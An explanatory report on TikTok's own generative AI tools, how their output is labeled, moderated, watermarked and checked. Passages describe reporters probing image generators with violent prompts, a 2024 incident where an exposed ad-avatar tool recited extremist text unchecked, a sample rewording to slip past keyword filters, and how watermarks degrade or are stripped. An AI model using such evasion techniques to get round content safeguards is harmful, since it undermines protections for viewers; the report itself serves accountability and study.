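# TikTok's own generative AI features and how their output is labeled

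## What generative tools has TikTok built, and how did their output come to be labeled?

TikTok is a short-video app with more than a billion users, who supply most of its content by filming clips in the app or uploading ones made elsewhere. Since August 2022, the company has also given them generative AI tools, which produce new pictures, video, sound or text from an instruction or existing material. TikTok puts an "AI-generated" label on posts made with its own AI effects and requires users to label some of the AI-made material they bring from elsewhere.

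On TikTok, an effect is something a user applies to a video while filming or editing. An ordinary filter makes a preset change to what the camera recorded, such as warming the colors or adding cartoon ears to a head. An AI effect uses generative AI to create or change images, video or sound, so the result can contain things that were never in front of the camera. The distinction is not sharp, since a beauty filter may retouch a face or redraw it, and viewers often cannot tell which.

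TikTok both makes AI tools and hosts what people post. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI in February 2023 and backed by TikTok from the start, names these roles. It addresses builders of the technology, creators who use it, and distributors who spread the results, and it gives social media platforms as an example of organizations that can belong to several groups. Under the framework, builders should mark what their tools produce and publish rules for using them. Distributors should label synthetic material when they confidently detect it, and act against harmful synthetic material.

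TikTok has tended to speak as a distributor. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) quotes TikTok's case study for the nonprofit. In it, the company asked builders to put more provenance information (a record of where a file came from) into their models' output, because this "would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts." The request is fair for clips from other companies' generators, whose origin TikTok has to work out or take on trust. It hardly applies to TikTok's own tools, because the company can record the origin when it creates a file.

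### AI Greenscreen

In August 2022, TikTok added AI Greenscreen, an effect that generated an image from a few words typed by the user (the prompt) and made it the background of their video. According to Silicon Republic, users tapped Effects beside the record button, searched for "AI greenscreen", typed a prompt and tapped Create.

Text-to-image tools were new to most people that summer. Google had not released its Imagen model to the public, and Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were still in beta. According to Popular Science's *TikTok’s new AI art filter riffs on your text*, a few million people at most had access to one until TikTok offered its own to more than a billion. TikTok's version was much cruder than the others. It produced swirling, dreamlike patterns, which suited its suggested prompts, such as "astronaut in the ocean". People typed in their names or birthdays to see what came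 out.

On August 15, 2022, James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge, posted the results of prompts about the assassination of political figures. Andreikovets identified the figures as Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Boris Johnson in *TikTok has launched its own in-app image generator*. According to The Verge's article, which Technology Times republished, the images for Biden and Johnson were mostly abstract swirls, though Johnson's face was just about recognizable. The Verge added that his blond hair makes him easy to caricature. TechCrunch also tried to make the effect break TikTok's rules. Between them, the two outlets tested "naked model on beach", which produced flesh tones with bright oranges and blues, and "man killing another man", which produced a pattern of red, grey and white. Popular Science found nothing remotely graphic in any of the results.

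Vincent wrote that output this abstract was "unlikely to cause much harm." Popular Science added that vague pictures also hid the social biases that image generators tend to show, and that a realistic generator would have drawn criticism on an app already infamous for misinformation. PetaPixel's *TikTok Brings Basic AI-Generated Art to the Masses* (2022) noted how many children use the app and said a photorealistic version could have been a disaster for them. It is less clear whether TikTok chose the vagueness for these reasons. The Verge thought it might be intentional but gave the cost of computing power as another motive, and PetaPixel took the crude pictures as a sign of how hard it is to build an image generator.

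Reporters ran only a few tests, all in the effect's first days, and there was a counterexample. Nylon reported that people who entered a birthday of September 11 got fiery images of the Twin Towers, so an innocent prompt can produce a picture that is abstract but still recognizable and upsetting.

A larger weakness in the argument is that the images were harmless only because they were blurry. The tests produced an image for every prompt, with no refusals. Given the same prompts, a model that renders faces and places convincingly may produce a picture of a politician's murder that passes for a news photograph. Viewers can tell without a label that a swirl of paint is not a photograph, but they may need one for a realistic image. A company with a better model therefore has to refuse some prompts, check the output, and tell viewers how the images were made.

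By 2026 the models were much better. In February, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted the screenwriter's reaction to a new AI tool: "It's likely over for us." One person's alarm doesn't measure the tool's quality, but nobody had reacted that way to AI Greenscreen.

### The label and naming rules of 2023

TikTok wrote its first labeling rule while its own image generator was still crude. Early in 2023 it added a synthetic media policy to its Community Guidelines that required a label on AI-generated content with realistic images, audio or video. In August a switch for labeling this content appeared on the upload screen. Tubefilter (2023), citing screenshots found by the social media commentator Matt Navarra, reported that the switch sat just below the setting for disclosing advertisements, with a warning that unlabeled content might be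 removed. Tubefilter also complained that TikTok was not clear about what "realistic scenes" meant.

TikTok made the formal announcement on September 19, 2023, in *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023). It covered a tool for creators, an automatic label and the names of effects, all at different stages.

TikTok began rolling out the tool for creators that week. It let them label any content "completely generated or significantly edited by AI", wherever they had made it. A sticker or caption would still satisfy the policy. Creator disclosure of this kind depends on the honesty and attention of the person posting.

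TikTok was only testing the automatic label. It said that it "eventually" planned to automatically apply an "AI-generated" label to content that it detected as made or edited with AI. It had consulted David Rand of MIT about the wording, and quoted his finding that people in different demographic groups around the world widely understand "AI generated" to mean content that AI has generated. The finding supports the choice of words but doesn't show whether viewers notice the label or act on it.

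TikTok said it was renaming its AI effects so that both the name and the effect label on the video would include "AI", and that it had updated its guidelines for Effect House creators, the outside designers who build effects for the app, to do the same. Mia Sato described this as a requirement in The Verge's *TikTok introduces a way to label AI-generated content*. TikTok gave clarity as its reason and did not mention Bold Glamour, a filter that had caused controversy earlier that year by making people look younger and more conventionally attractive. According to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok says it’s working on automatic AI content detection*, some critics had objected to the beauty standard, and others objected that TikTok did not at first disclose that the filter used AI. Including "AI" in the filter's name addresses the second complaint, but only if TikTok counts the filter as an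 AI effect, and the announcement did not define the term.

For a time, TikTok's help text told creators that they did not need to label a video made only with TikTok effects, because the effect's name already gave viewers the context. Creators who also altered the video with another AI tool still had to disclose that. By May 2024, TikTok said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that it labeled content made with its AI effects and would start labeling some AI-generated uploads from other platforms. Its policy page, *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, now describes the labeling of its own effects as automatic.

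All these labels mean roughly the same thing to a viewer, but they rest on different evidence. When a clip comes from a TikTok effect, the company has a record of the effect. When a creator turns on the switch, TikTok relies on the creator's word. When TikTok's detection software flags an upload, the label rests on an inference, which can be wrong. TikTok said in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that over the past year it had added context to its labels to show which of the three reasons applied. It also said that its labeling methods together had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos, but it gave no separate count for its own tools.

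### Where TikTok drew the line

People use AI to remove a blemish, clean up a recording or invent a whole scene. A rule that treated these uses alike would label a great many ordinary videos. Adobe warned in its own case study for the Partnership on AI that minor AI edits would soon be so common that the presence or absence of a label might no longer be much help in judging whether to trust a picture. The summary of TikTok's case study, Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, lists deciding which uses of AI to label as one of the challenges the company faced.

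TikTok's AI-labeling switch is for content that is wholly generated or significantly edited with AI, so it doesn't cover light touch-ups. Creators must label AI-generated content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people. For example, labeling is optional for a cartoon fox made with an outside image generator, but required for an AI-generated street interview that looks real.

TikTok says it labels content made with its own AI effects, whether or not the content looks realistic. A dreamlike background made with AI Greenscreen would therefore get a label even though it fails the realism test. The same picture from another company's generator could appear without a label, so viewers cannot conclude that an unlabeled fantasy image was made without AI.

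The Partnership on AI would go further than TikTok's compulsory rule. It recommends disclosure by default even for artistic uses, in a form that does not spoil the work, because creative material can mislead by accident. It acknowledges that the threshold for disclosure is unsettled, and may revise its framework to clarify what is "synthetic enough" to disclose. Under the framework, what counts as highly realistic varies with the audience's media literacy and region, so two careful creators could judge the same clip differently. Worked examples would help creators decide. The Partnership's analysis credits the video company Synthesia with specific examples, about sexual health and cryptocurrency, and reports from TikTok the general aim of supporting creative expression while reducing harm.

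TikTok's policy bans some AI-generated content even when it is labeled, including fake crisis events, false endorsements by public figures, any likeness of a person under 18, and the likeness of a private adult who has not given permission.

### Later tools

TikTok's later tools are either features for anyone who posts or part of Symphony, a suite for advertisers. Several do not produce synthetic pictures.

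- **June 2024:** Symphony. PPC Land dates its launch to this month and describes its first component, Symphony Assistant, as a helper for brainstorming and spotting trends. Generative features in the video editor for advertisers followed in January 2025.
- **May 2025:** AI Alive, which turns a photo into a short video.
- **Autumn 2025:** Smart Split and AI Outline. According to WeRSM's *TikTok Can Now Use AI to Turn Your Long Videos Into Short*, Smart Split cuts a video of more than a minute into short vertical clips with captions, and AI Outline writes a plan for a video, with titles, hooks and hashtags.
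- **November 2025:** AI Editor Pro. TikTok named it as a source of AI-generated content that would carry invisible watermarks, without describing what it makes.
- **April 2026:** Seedance 2.0 in Symphony. Tubefilter's *TikTok is turning ByteDance’s AI video generator in a brand’s best friend* (2026) reported that advertisers could now use this video generator from ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok.
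- **June 2026:** Symphony Agent, which generates promotions from trending campaigns and from text and visual prompts, as described in Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok adds new AI creation tools for marketers*.
- **August 2026:** Seedance 2.5, a video model designed for longer clips, which TikTok rolled out early in the month (Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok rolls out Dreamina Seedance 2.5*). Two weeks later came AI-generated introductions for people who stream on TikTok Live (Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok Live adds AI-generated intros*).

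Symphony was certainly still available in late 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools* on November 9 that it had just received the latest Seedance model. In November 2025, TikTok was promoting Smart Split and AI Outline and named AI Editor Pro, but this does not prove that all three were still available a year later. The press reports on AI Greenscreen date from its launch, so they do not show whether the effect is still in the app.

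Availability can also differ by country, and so can the company responsible. TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC replaced TikTok, Inc. as provider of the US platform on January 22, 2026, according to the new company's filing, TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). The report uses "TikTok" as short for the new company. A promise from "TikTok" may therefore come from the US company or from the business that runs the app elsewhere, and it does not necessarily bind both. Announcement dates also vary by region. TikTok (2026) published a version of its November 2025 announcement about labels and watermarks for sub-Saharan Africa on March 10, 2026.

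## How does AI Alive work, and what does TikTok check before a clip is posted?

TikTok launched AI Alive on May 13, 2025, as its first image-to-video feature, which generates a clip from a single still picture. According to TikTok's *Introducing AI Alive* (2025), it works only in the Story Camera, where people make temporary posts called Stories.

To animate a photo, such as the calm sunset in one of TikTok's examples, the user taps the blue "+" at the top of the Inbox or Profile page, chooses the photo from the Story Album and taps the AI Alive icon at the right of the editing page. The app then asks for a prompt. Users can pick a suggested one or type their own, according to Lindsey Gamble's *TikTok Launches AI Alive to Turn Photos into Animated Videos*. In the hands-on account in TechYes' *Tiktok ai alive prompt photo image video*, a reporter found the box already filled with "make this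 photo come alive". Prompts can also describe particular actions. For a picture of two pets, Tom's Guide's *TikTok AI Alive now lets you turn your photos into videos* suggests "Dog rolls onto its back while the cat spins".

In one of TikTok's examples, a sunset photo becomes a clip in which the sky gradually changes color, clouds drift and waves crash in the distance. The software has to invent the sound and the direction of the clouds, because the photo records neither. It also invents movement for people. In TikTok's other example, a group selfie becomes a clip that highlights the "subtle gestures and expressions" of friends or family. Unlike an invented wave, which is harmless, an invented smile or glance appears to be something a real person did.

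The reporter usually waited a few minutes for a clip of a few seconds. The creator can then post the clip as a Story, with an AI-generated label and embedded metadata. The Story appears on the creator's profile and can also appear in the Following feed and the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, so strangers can see a clip made for friends.

### The checks, in order

TikTok says its moderation technology reviews the photo, the prompt and the finished video before the creator sees the video. Another check takes place when the creator decides to post, and viewers can report the Story after that. TikTok doesn't state the purpose of each step, so readers have to infer it from what there is to inspect at that point.

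A check on the photo can stop a request before the software generates anything. Suppose someone has drawn a swastika in the sand of the sunset photo, and the user keeps the ready-made prompt. The prompt is harmless, so only the photo shows the problem at this stage, though the finished video would probably show the symbol too. Checking the photo may also be the best chance to catch a known illegal image. In its April 2026 filing in California, TikTok described comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. An animated version consists of new frames, which may no longer match the fingerprint. The filing covers uploads in general and does not mention AI Alive.

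Checking the prompt can catch problems that checks on the photo and the finished clip may miss. If a user uploads a photo of only sea and sky and asks for a missile to hit the shore, a check on the photo would find nothing wrong. If the user names a real town and asks for an attack on it, the clip may show only an explosion on an unidentifiable beach, which could pass for fantasy. For written material such as comments and hashtags, TikTok says it uses keyword lists and software that interprets context. A keyword list alone would be easy to get around, for instance by asking for a bright streak to fall from the sky and light up the water.

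A check on the finished video could catch the explosion however the user worded the request. It could also catch harm that comes from combining an innocent photo with innocent words. For example, a photo of a politician waving, with a request to hold the right arm out straight, might produce a Nazi salute. The software may also add things nobody asked for, and the reporter who tried AI Alive hoped it would not insert new people into pictures. The timing of TikTok's check matters because once a clip is on the screen, the creator can record it and send it elsewhere without posting it on TikTok.

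**Posting.** The original sunset clip would pass all these checks, but its creator could then add a caption saying that a chemical plant was on fire and residents should leave. The caption would turn the red sky into false evidence of a disaster, and only a check at posting could take it into account. TikTok has not explained what its final check on an AI Alive Story examines, but it may simply be the company's general review of posts. TikTok told California that automated systems in this review look at keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio before publication. They automatically remove a post when they are highly confident that it breaks the rules, and send less certain cases to human moderators.

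**Reports from viewers.** Software can't recognize some abuse from the file alone, because the harm depends on facts outside it. For example, someone could animate a beach photo of a former partner so that she blows a kiss to the camera, and nothing in the clip would show that she objects. TikTok's rule on such clips depends on somebody telling it about them. According to its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, the ban on using a private adult's likeness without permission applies "if we become aware" of the misuse. The former partner has to see the Story or hear about it before she can report it, and by then other people have seen it. TikTok also sends some videos with high view counts to human moderators, but a humiliating clip that circulates within one school may never get enough views.

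An extra check helps only if it can detect the problem. TikTok gave no miss rates when it announced AI Alive, but suppose for illustration that the checks on the photo, the prompt and the finished video each miss one in ten abusive requests when the abuse is visible there. If the abuse is visible in all three and the misses are independent, one abusive request in a thousand gets through. If it is visible only in the prompt, one in ten gets through.

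### What TikTok has not disclosed

TikTok did not name the model behind AI Alive in its announcement. Symphony's later use of ByteDance's Seedance does not show that AI Alive uses it too, because TikTok's US terms of service allow for other companies' software in its generative features.

TikTok also did not say how often the checks miss abuse or block something harmless. The reporter's one failed request was for a cat to jump, in an anime style. A technical fault could have caused the failure, or a safety check could have blocked a harmless prompt, and a user has no obvious way to tell which.

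TikTok's figures for the whole platform don't show how well its checks on AI Alive clips work. TikTok told California that in 2024, over 96% of the content its automated technology removed for breaking the rules came down before anyone had viewed it. That percentage leaves out everything the technology missed. TikTok also reported to the EU that in the second half of 2025 it removed 170,680 videos posted in EU countries for breaking its rules on edited media and AI-generated content. Users in the EU had viewed such videos about 513 million times, so plenty of this material is evidently seen before TikTok acts. The count combines all sources, so it doesn't show whether any of the videos came from AI Alive.

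The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. ECNL, a civil society organization in The Hague, reviewed the assessments of five platforms, including TikTok, in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). The review covered fundamental rights across each platform and did not single out AI tools. ECNL found that TikTok cited its total of proactive removals as evidence that its measures worked, without estimating how much illegal content it missed or how many removals were mistakes. TikTok also rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without giving the assessment behind the rating.

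ECNL compared TikTok's reported accuracy of over 98% for automated moderation with the results of user complaints. In the first half of 2025, users made more than 3 million complaints, and TikTok reinstated around 1.3 million pieces of content, or about 43%. Both figures could be correct, because people tend to appeal when they think a removal was wrong, and human moderators may have made some of the removals. But a single accuracy figure gives little information, and neither number measures harmful content that stayed up.

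KGI's *Measuring Risk I*, a report from Georgetown University, gives some reason to want outside tests as well as better figures. It compared Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits and found significant gaps between the companies' public claims and the evidence of how they handled risks, with a particular focus on minors. It covers platform design and recommendations, so it is not evidence that AI Alive's checks fail.

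For the March 2026 report on disinformation, companies were asked for their policies against manipulative practices by AI systems that generate or alter content. TikTok answered with its rules for posts, its labels and a general statement about improving detection, but did not describe any screening of photos or prompts. It also said that new AI systems go through a compliance review if they meet "certain thresholds", which it did not specify.

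TikTok also has not said when human moderators might review AI Alive content. When it announced the feature, it mentioned only "moderation technology" for the checks before a creator sees the clip. Its US terms allow both automated tools and human moderators to review users' content, including prompts, uploaded files and the results.

The announcement didn't mention any age or country limits. TikTok's US terms say that it may disable or restrict some features for people under 18, but they don't list AI Alive among those features. In the same filing, the company said that posts by anyone under 16 cannot appear in the For You feed, which limits how far their clips can spread but doesn't stop them from making clips.

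TikTok promotes AI Alive for group selfies, but its announcement does not mention asking friends before animating them. Its US terms forbid uploads that break laws requiring the consent of the people pictured, which leaves the user to get that consent.

TikTok's rule on AI-generated likenesses of children is unclear, because the March 2026 report gives two versions of it. One bans likenesses of anyone under 18, while the other bans only those that pose a risk of sexualization, bullying or privacy concerns. A parent who animates a child's beach photo would break the first version but might not break the second. TikTok has not said which version AI Alive applies, or whether it tries to estimate the age of people in photos.

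TikTok also promises much less in its terms than in its announcement. It doesn't guarantee that its generative features will be safe, and it says it has no obligation to screen posts in advance. Users accept the risk that a result may be "objectionable, inappropriate, unlawful". *Generative AI Feature Liability Disclaimer*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, recorded that wording in the version of May 5, 2026. Such disclaimers protect a company from lawsuits. They don't show that the checks are missing or weak, but TikTok doesn't promise US users in its terms that the checks will work.

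### The Symphony avatar incident

In June 2024, almost a year before AI Alive, TikTok accidentally let people use another generative tool, Symphony Digital Avatars, without its safeguards. The tool makes video advertisements with realistic presenters, who speak a script supplied by the advertiser. 404 Media's *TikTok Introduces AI Avatars for Ads* described stock avatars and custom ones made for a brand.

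According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 790*, TikTok released Symphony on June 17, and CNN reported the problem on June 21. Only people with a TikTok advertising account should have had access, but PetaPixel's *TikTok’s AI Video Generator Let Avatars Recite Hitler’s ‘Mein Kampf’* (2024) explained that TikTok had mistakenly posted a link to an internal version, which any TikTok user could open.

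CNN reporter Jon Sarlin said any words CNN entered produced a video of a cheerful avatar reciting them. The scripts included an excerpt from *Mein Kampf*, Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America", the white supremacist slogan known as the 14 words, and an instruction to drink bleach. The clips had no watermark or other sign that AI had made them, as PhoneArena also reported. Net Influencer's *TikTok's AI Avatars Gone Wild* noted that the exposed version lacked the official one's moderation and watermarks.

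TikTok told CNN that a technical error, since resolved, had let "an extremely small number of users" use the test version for a few days. It also said it would have rejected CNN's clips if the network had tried to upload them. PetaPixel reported that TikTok did not respond to a follow-up question about preventing a similar mistake.

The incident shows that one release error can remove every safeguard built into a tool at once. Calculations that assume checks fail independently do not account for such an error. The incident does not show that AI Alive's checks fail when they are running, because it involved a different tool and the exposed version had no content checks. TikTok has not said whether AI Alive's checks are built into the tool or run in a separate system that would keep working if the company released the wrong version.

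TikTok's reply also relied entirely on the check at upload, which CNN did not test. Even a perfect check would have protected only TikTok's own viewers, because anyone who had made a clip could still have shared it on another service. TikTok withdrew the internal version, but the videos already made with it remained, according to heise online's *TikTok's AI avatars speak Hitler's words*, and they had no watermark showing where they came from.

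## How can a clip made with TikTok's AI be recognized after it leaves the app?

People can save a clip made with AI Alive, send it to a chat, or post it on another site with a caption its maker didn't write. Three signals could still show where it came from.

The AI-generated label appears on the TikTok post, so people see it only when they watch the clip there. Content Credentials are metadata inside the file, and any app that rewrites the file can remove them. An invisible watermark is a slight change to the picture or sound itself, so a copy can carry it even without the metadata. Reading the credentials or the watermark requires software. The TikTok logo on many saved videos shows where someone posted a clip, but it also appears on real footage, so it doesn't show that a clip was made with AI.

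### How Content Credentials work

C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, calls the record in the file a manifest. For an animated sunset photo, the process would run like this:

1. The software that makes the clip writes a statement of how it did so. The statement might record that generative AI produced the video, with the date and the name of the tool.
2. The software links the statement to that one file. It runs the file's data through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters, and adds the string to the record. Changing a single pixel would produce a different string.
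3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. When someone uploads the clip elsewhere, the other platform's software calculates the hash again, compares it with the one in the record and checks the signature. If everything matches and the platform trusts the signer, it can apply a label of its own.

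The hash would not be enough without the signature, because someone who altered the sunset clip could calculate a new hash. They could not sign the new record as TikTok. Fortune (2024) described the system as "tamper-evident", meaning that people can tell if the content or its attached data has changed. The system does not prevent changes or stop a copy from circulating without a record.

A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed this statement about this file, and that neither has changed since. It does not prove that the statement is true. If a company's software wrongly recorded an AI-generated clip as camera footage, the signature would still be valid. TikTok knows when AI Alive has made a clip, so its statement on that point is probably right. But the credential cannot show whether the people in the original photo agreed to be animated, or whether a caption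 added later is accurate. It may not identify the creator either, because creators can include their name or remain anonymous, according to Fortune.

As The Business of Fashion explained, the system also requires both the maker of the AI tool and the platform that distributes the result to use the standard. A site that ignores credentials would show the sunset clip without a label even if the record were intact.

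### How an invisible watermark works

TikTok did not explain its method when it announced its watermark in 2025, but an old technique called spread-spectrum watermarking shows how a change too faint to see can still be detectable. Viewers would not notice if software divided a frame into 10,000 patches and, following a secret list, made half of them one step brighter on a 256-step scale and the other half one step darker.

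The software checks for the mark by adding up the brightness of the patches on the "brighter" list and subtracting the brightness of the rest. In an unmarked picture, the two sums roughly cancel out. If patches vary independently by about 20 steps, the difference will typically be about 2,000 above or below zero. The mark shifts the difference by 10,000, five times as much, so a result near 10,000 is fairly strong evidence that the mark is there.

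Damage weakens this evidence gradually, whereas a hash either matches or doesn't. If compression removes four-fifths of the change, the mark adds only 2,000 to the total, an amount an unmarked picture could easily reach by chance. The software could accept lower totals as proof, but it would then wrongly detect marks in more unmarked pictures.

Newer watermarking systems use one neural network trained to add the mark and another trained to find it. The mark can be a simple flag or carry a message. C2PA allows a watermark to contain a key that software can use to look up a lost credential in a database. TikTok did not say in its 2025 announcement whether its watermark works this way, only that it would help the company label content more reliably and give it more context about changes.

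The watermark also differs from Content Credentials in who can read it. Any platform can build a reader for Content Credentials because the C2PA standard is open. TikTok said in November 2025 that its watermark was one "that only we can read, making it harder for others to remove," and TikTok (2026) repeated this in March. The secrecy may protect the watermark, but it also prevents another site that receives the sunset clip from checking for it.

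### How TikTok adopted the signals

TikTok started by reading other companies' credentials. On May 9, 2024, it announced in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* that it had begun reading them on images and videos, and that audio-only files would follow. For example, TikTok could label an image from OpenAI's DALL-E that carried credentials without any action by the person posting it. TikTok warned that the number of automatic labels might grow slowly at first, because the method works only on files that already carry the metadata.

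In the same announcement, TikTok promised that "over the coming months" it would attach credentials to its own content, which would stay on the file after a download. Anyone could then use C2PA's Verify tool to learn when, where and how a clip had been made or edited. When TikTok launched AI Alive a year later, it said the clips would carry C2PA metadata. TikTok's policy page still says the company is "working to attach" credentials, but the page also lists TikTok's old C2PA membership status, so the wording is probably out of date. In November 2025, TikTok spoke of continuing to add credentials.

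That November announcement introduced the invisible watermark, because labels and metadata can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. TikTok planned to add the watermark to the output of "TikTok tools like AI Editor Pro" and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. If an AI-generated video arrives with another company's credentials, TikTok can read them and add its own watermark, so it may still recognize the video if someone later saves it, edits it and uploads it again without the credentials. Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC* likewise described a signal that TikTok's own systems could detect after the visible label had gone.

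In July 2026, TikTok, already a general member of C2PA, joined its steering committee. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) dates TikTok's announcement to July 10. C2PA (2026) made its own announcement on July 27, saying that the company would help guide the standard's technical development. TikTok therefore has a say in the open system while also running a private one, which was named VeraDura by November.

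### What happens to one clip

Suppose someone saves the sunset clip from TikTok. One friend sends it through a messaging app that compresses it, and another records it as it plays on a phone screen.

| Signal | Intact download | Compressed copy | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated label | Stays on the TikTok post | Absent | Visible if it was on the screen |
| Content Credentials | Should remain, according to TikTok | Usually lost or no longer valid | Lost |
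| Invisible watermark | Should remain, if TikTok added one | May survive | May survive |

An intact download is the easiest clip to recognize. The file has not changed since TikTok signed it, so the Verify tool should be able to read the credential. It is less certain that the clip has a watermark, because TikTok's November 2025 announcement did not mention AI Alive by name. A clip made in the summer of 2025 would also predate the watermark.

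The messaging app re-encodes the clip, decoding the video and saving it again in a smaller form. The result may look identical, but the data is different. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that the link between a credential and its file holds "only as long as the bytes do". The app may drop the credential, or keep it with a hash that no longer matches. A platform that supports the standard can avoid the problem by reading the credential before it compresses the video.

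Compression can also damage the watermark, because video formats save space by storing the differences between frames and rounding off fine detail, which includes faint marks. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked images, audio and video with 12 watermarking methods, then tested how well the marks survived 32 routine changes, including compression, resizing and cropping. PixelSeal gave the best balance for images and video, and AudioSeal did for sound.

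The researchers also tested fingerprints, which are codes that software calculates from a picture or recording and compares with a database. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file, so it works even on material that nobody marked. When the researchers tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered still images, at least one of the two recognized 69% of the copies. For video, they found that watermarks recognized more copies than fingerprints did when the software knew which message to look for.

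The benchmark covered only openly available models, so it did not test VeraDura, which is proprietary and could perform better or worse. The figures do show that a company's claim that its watermark is durable should be supported by measurements for particular kinds of damage.

TikTok could store a fingerprint of every clip its AI tools make, which might help it recognize copies that have lost their marks. But such a database would have to be very strict about matches. The best methods in the benchmark recognized up to 75.5% of altered images when the researchers allowed one false match in ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, a search through ten million stored items would produce one false match on average. A company would also need to calculate the fingerprint after adding a watermark, because the watermark changed one standard type of fingerprint so much that 62% of the images no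 longer matched their unmarked originals. Accounts of TikTok's public checker mention credentials and VeraDura but no fingerprint database.

A screen recording is a new file, and the phone does not copy TikTok's credential into it. If the AI-generated label was visible during the recording, it becomes part of the picture, where people can read it but credential software cannot. The watermark has to survive resizing and another round of compression. Tests of other companies' watermarks give some reason for caution. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector missed an AI-generated image in a photo of a screen, and it cited a Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. A photo of a screen is a harsher test than a direct recording, and researchers have designed at least one watermark, StegaStamp, to survive printing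 and rephotographing. TikTok's watermark may survive a screen recording, but the launch reports on VeraDura give no figures for screen recordings.

These changes all happen by accident in ordinary sharing. The benchmark did not test deliberate removal, which is harder to withstand. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that attackers can remove invisible watermarks of the kind that alter pixels. TikTok says that VeraDura is harder to remove, not that it is impossible to remove.

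### The public checker

Until 2026, someone who received the compressed sunset clip had no way to check it for TikTok's watermark. That summer, according to EBU, TikTok quietly opened a preview of a web page that checks for it. TikTok presented the finished version in London on November 19, and *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* (Elia, 2026) reported that it went into service the next day. The page is in TikTok's Transparency Center and can be used without an account (Libertad Digital, *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

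A user saves the file and uploads it to TikTok's checker through a browser. Elia lists JPG, PNG, WebP, MP4, MOV and MP3 among the accepted formats, with a limit of 20 MB for images and 100 MB for video and audio. TikTok says it does not store the files. The checker looks for Content Credentials and VeraDura. IT之家's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), a Chinese report based on TikTok's press release, describes VeraDura as more persistent than the credentials.

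Anyone can now use the checker to see whether TikTok detects its watermark in a clip, but TikTok still reads the watermark itself, so other platforms have not gained a detector of their own. In 2025, TikTok said that secrecy helped protect the watermark from removal. A public checker gives up some of that protection, because people who want to hide where a clip came from can use it too.

Reports differ on which tools the checker covers. Phelippeaux (2026), in *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d'IA générative*, wrote from the launch event that it detects AI only in content made with TikTok's tools. Elia says it also covers four other ByteDance apps: CapCut (video editing), Dreamina (image and video generation), Pippit (marketing material) and Hypic (photo editing). EBU's description of the preview names the same four. The wider coverage is more likely because the two more detailed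 accounts agree, and "TikTok's tools" was probably shorthand for TikTok and these related apps. It is less clear whether all four apps add VeraDura or some add only credentials.

It is also unclear how well the checker works for people in the United States. TikTok presented it to about ten European media outlets, and the launch reports do not mention US access. The checker is a web page that needs no account, so it may well open there. But a separate company has provided the US platform since January 2026, so clips made in the US app may not carry marks the checker can read.

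A positive result is good evidence that one of these tools made or edited the file if false alarms are rare, but they aren't rare for every watermark. In the benchmark, one type of detector for a method called TrustMark reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none, depending on the version. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise checking for the exact message expected instead of accepting anything that looks like a mark. The launch reports give no false-alarm rate for VeraDura and don't explain how the checker treats videos from other companies' generators that TikTok watermarked on upload. If those videos carry the same mark as TikTok's own output, the checker needs some way to tell them apart.

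Even a correct positive result does not mean that a video is false. The checker looks for editing as well as generation, so real footage altered with an AI tool could test positive. Elia points out that a historical reconstruction or an educational video can use AI without being meant to deceive anyone.

A negative result means much less, because the clip may have been made with another company's generator, or with a TikTok tool before the company introduced these signals. Copying may also have stripped the metadata and weakened the watermark. TikTok acknowledges these gaps, and EBU quotes its statement that "no AI detection tool is 100% foolproof."

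A negative result from a checker built to find clips from ByteDance's tools can be weak evidence that a clip isn't AI-generated. Suppose a newsroom checks a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI-generated, including 20 made with ByteDance's tools. The checker finds 15 of those 20 and raises no false alarms. Of the 985 clips that come back negative, 85 are still AI-generated, so the share has fallen only from 10% to just under 9%.

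Running the same file through other companies' checkers would help, but each has a limited range. According to EBU, Google's checker looks for marks from Google's tools, Meta's looks for marks from Meta's, and OpenAI's did not yet accept video. Nvidia's detector needs no watermark because it looks for statistical traces of AI generation, but EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version. If a clip has no marks, a journalist still has to find out who first posted it and whether anyone else filmed the same scene.

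## Do the labels work, and should the company that makes the tools also police them?

The outside test most relevant to TikTok's own tools is from October 2025. Over three weeks, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about 33%. TikTok labeled the content Indicator had made with the app's own AI tool, but none of the other AI videos.

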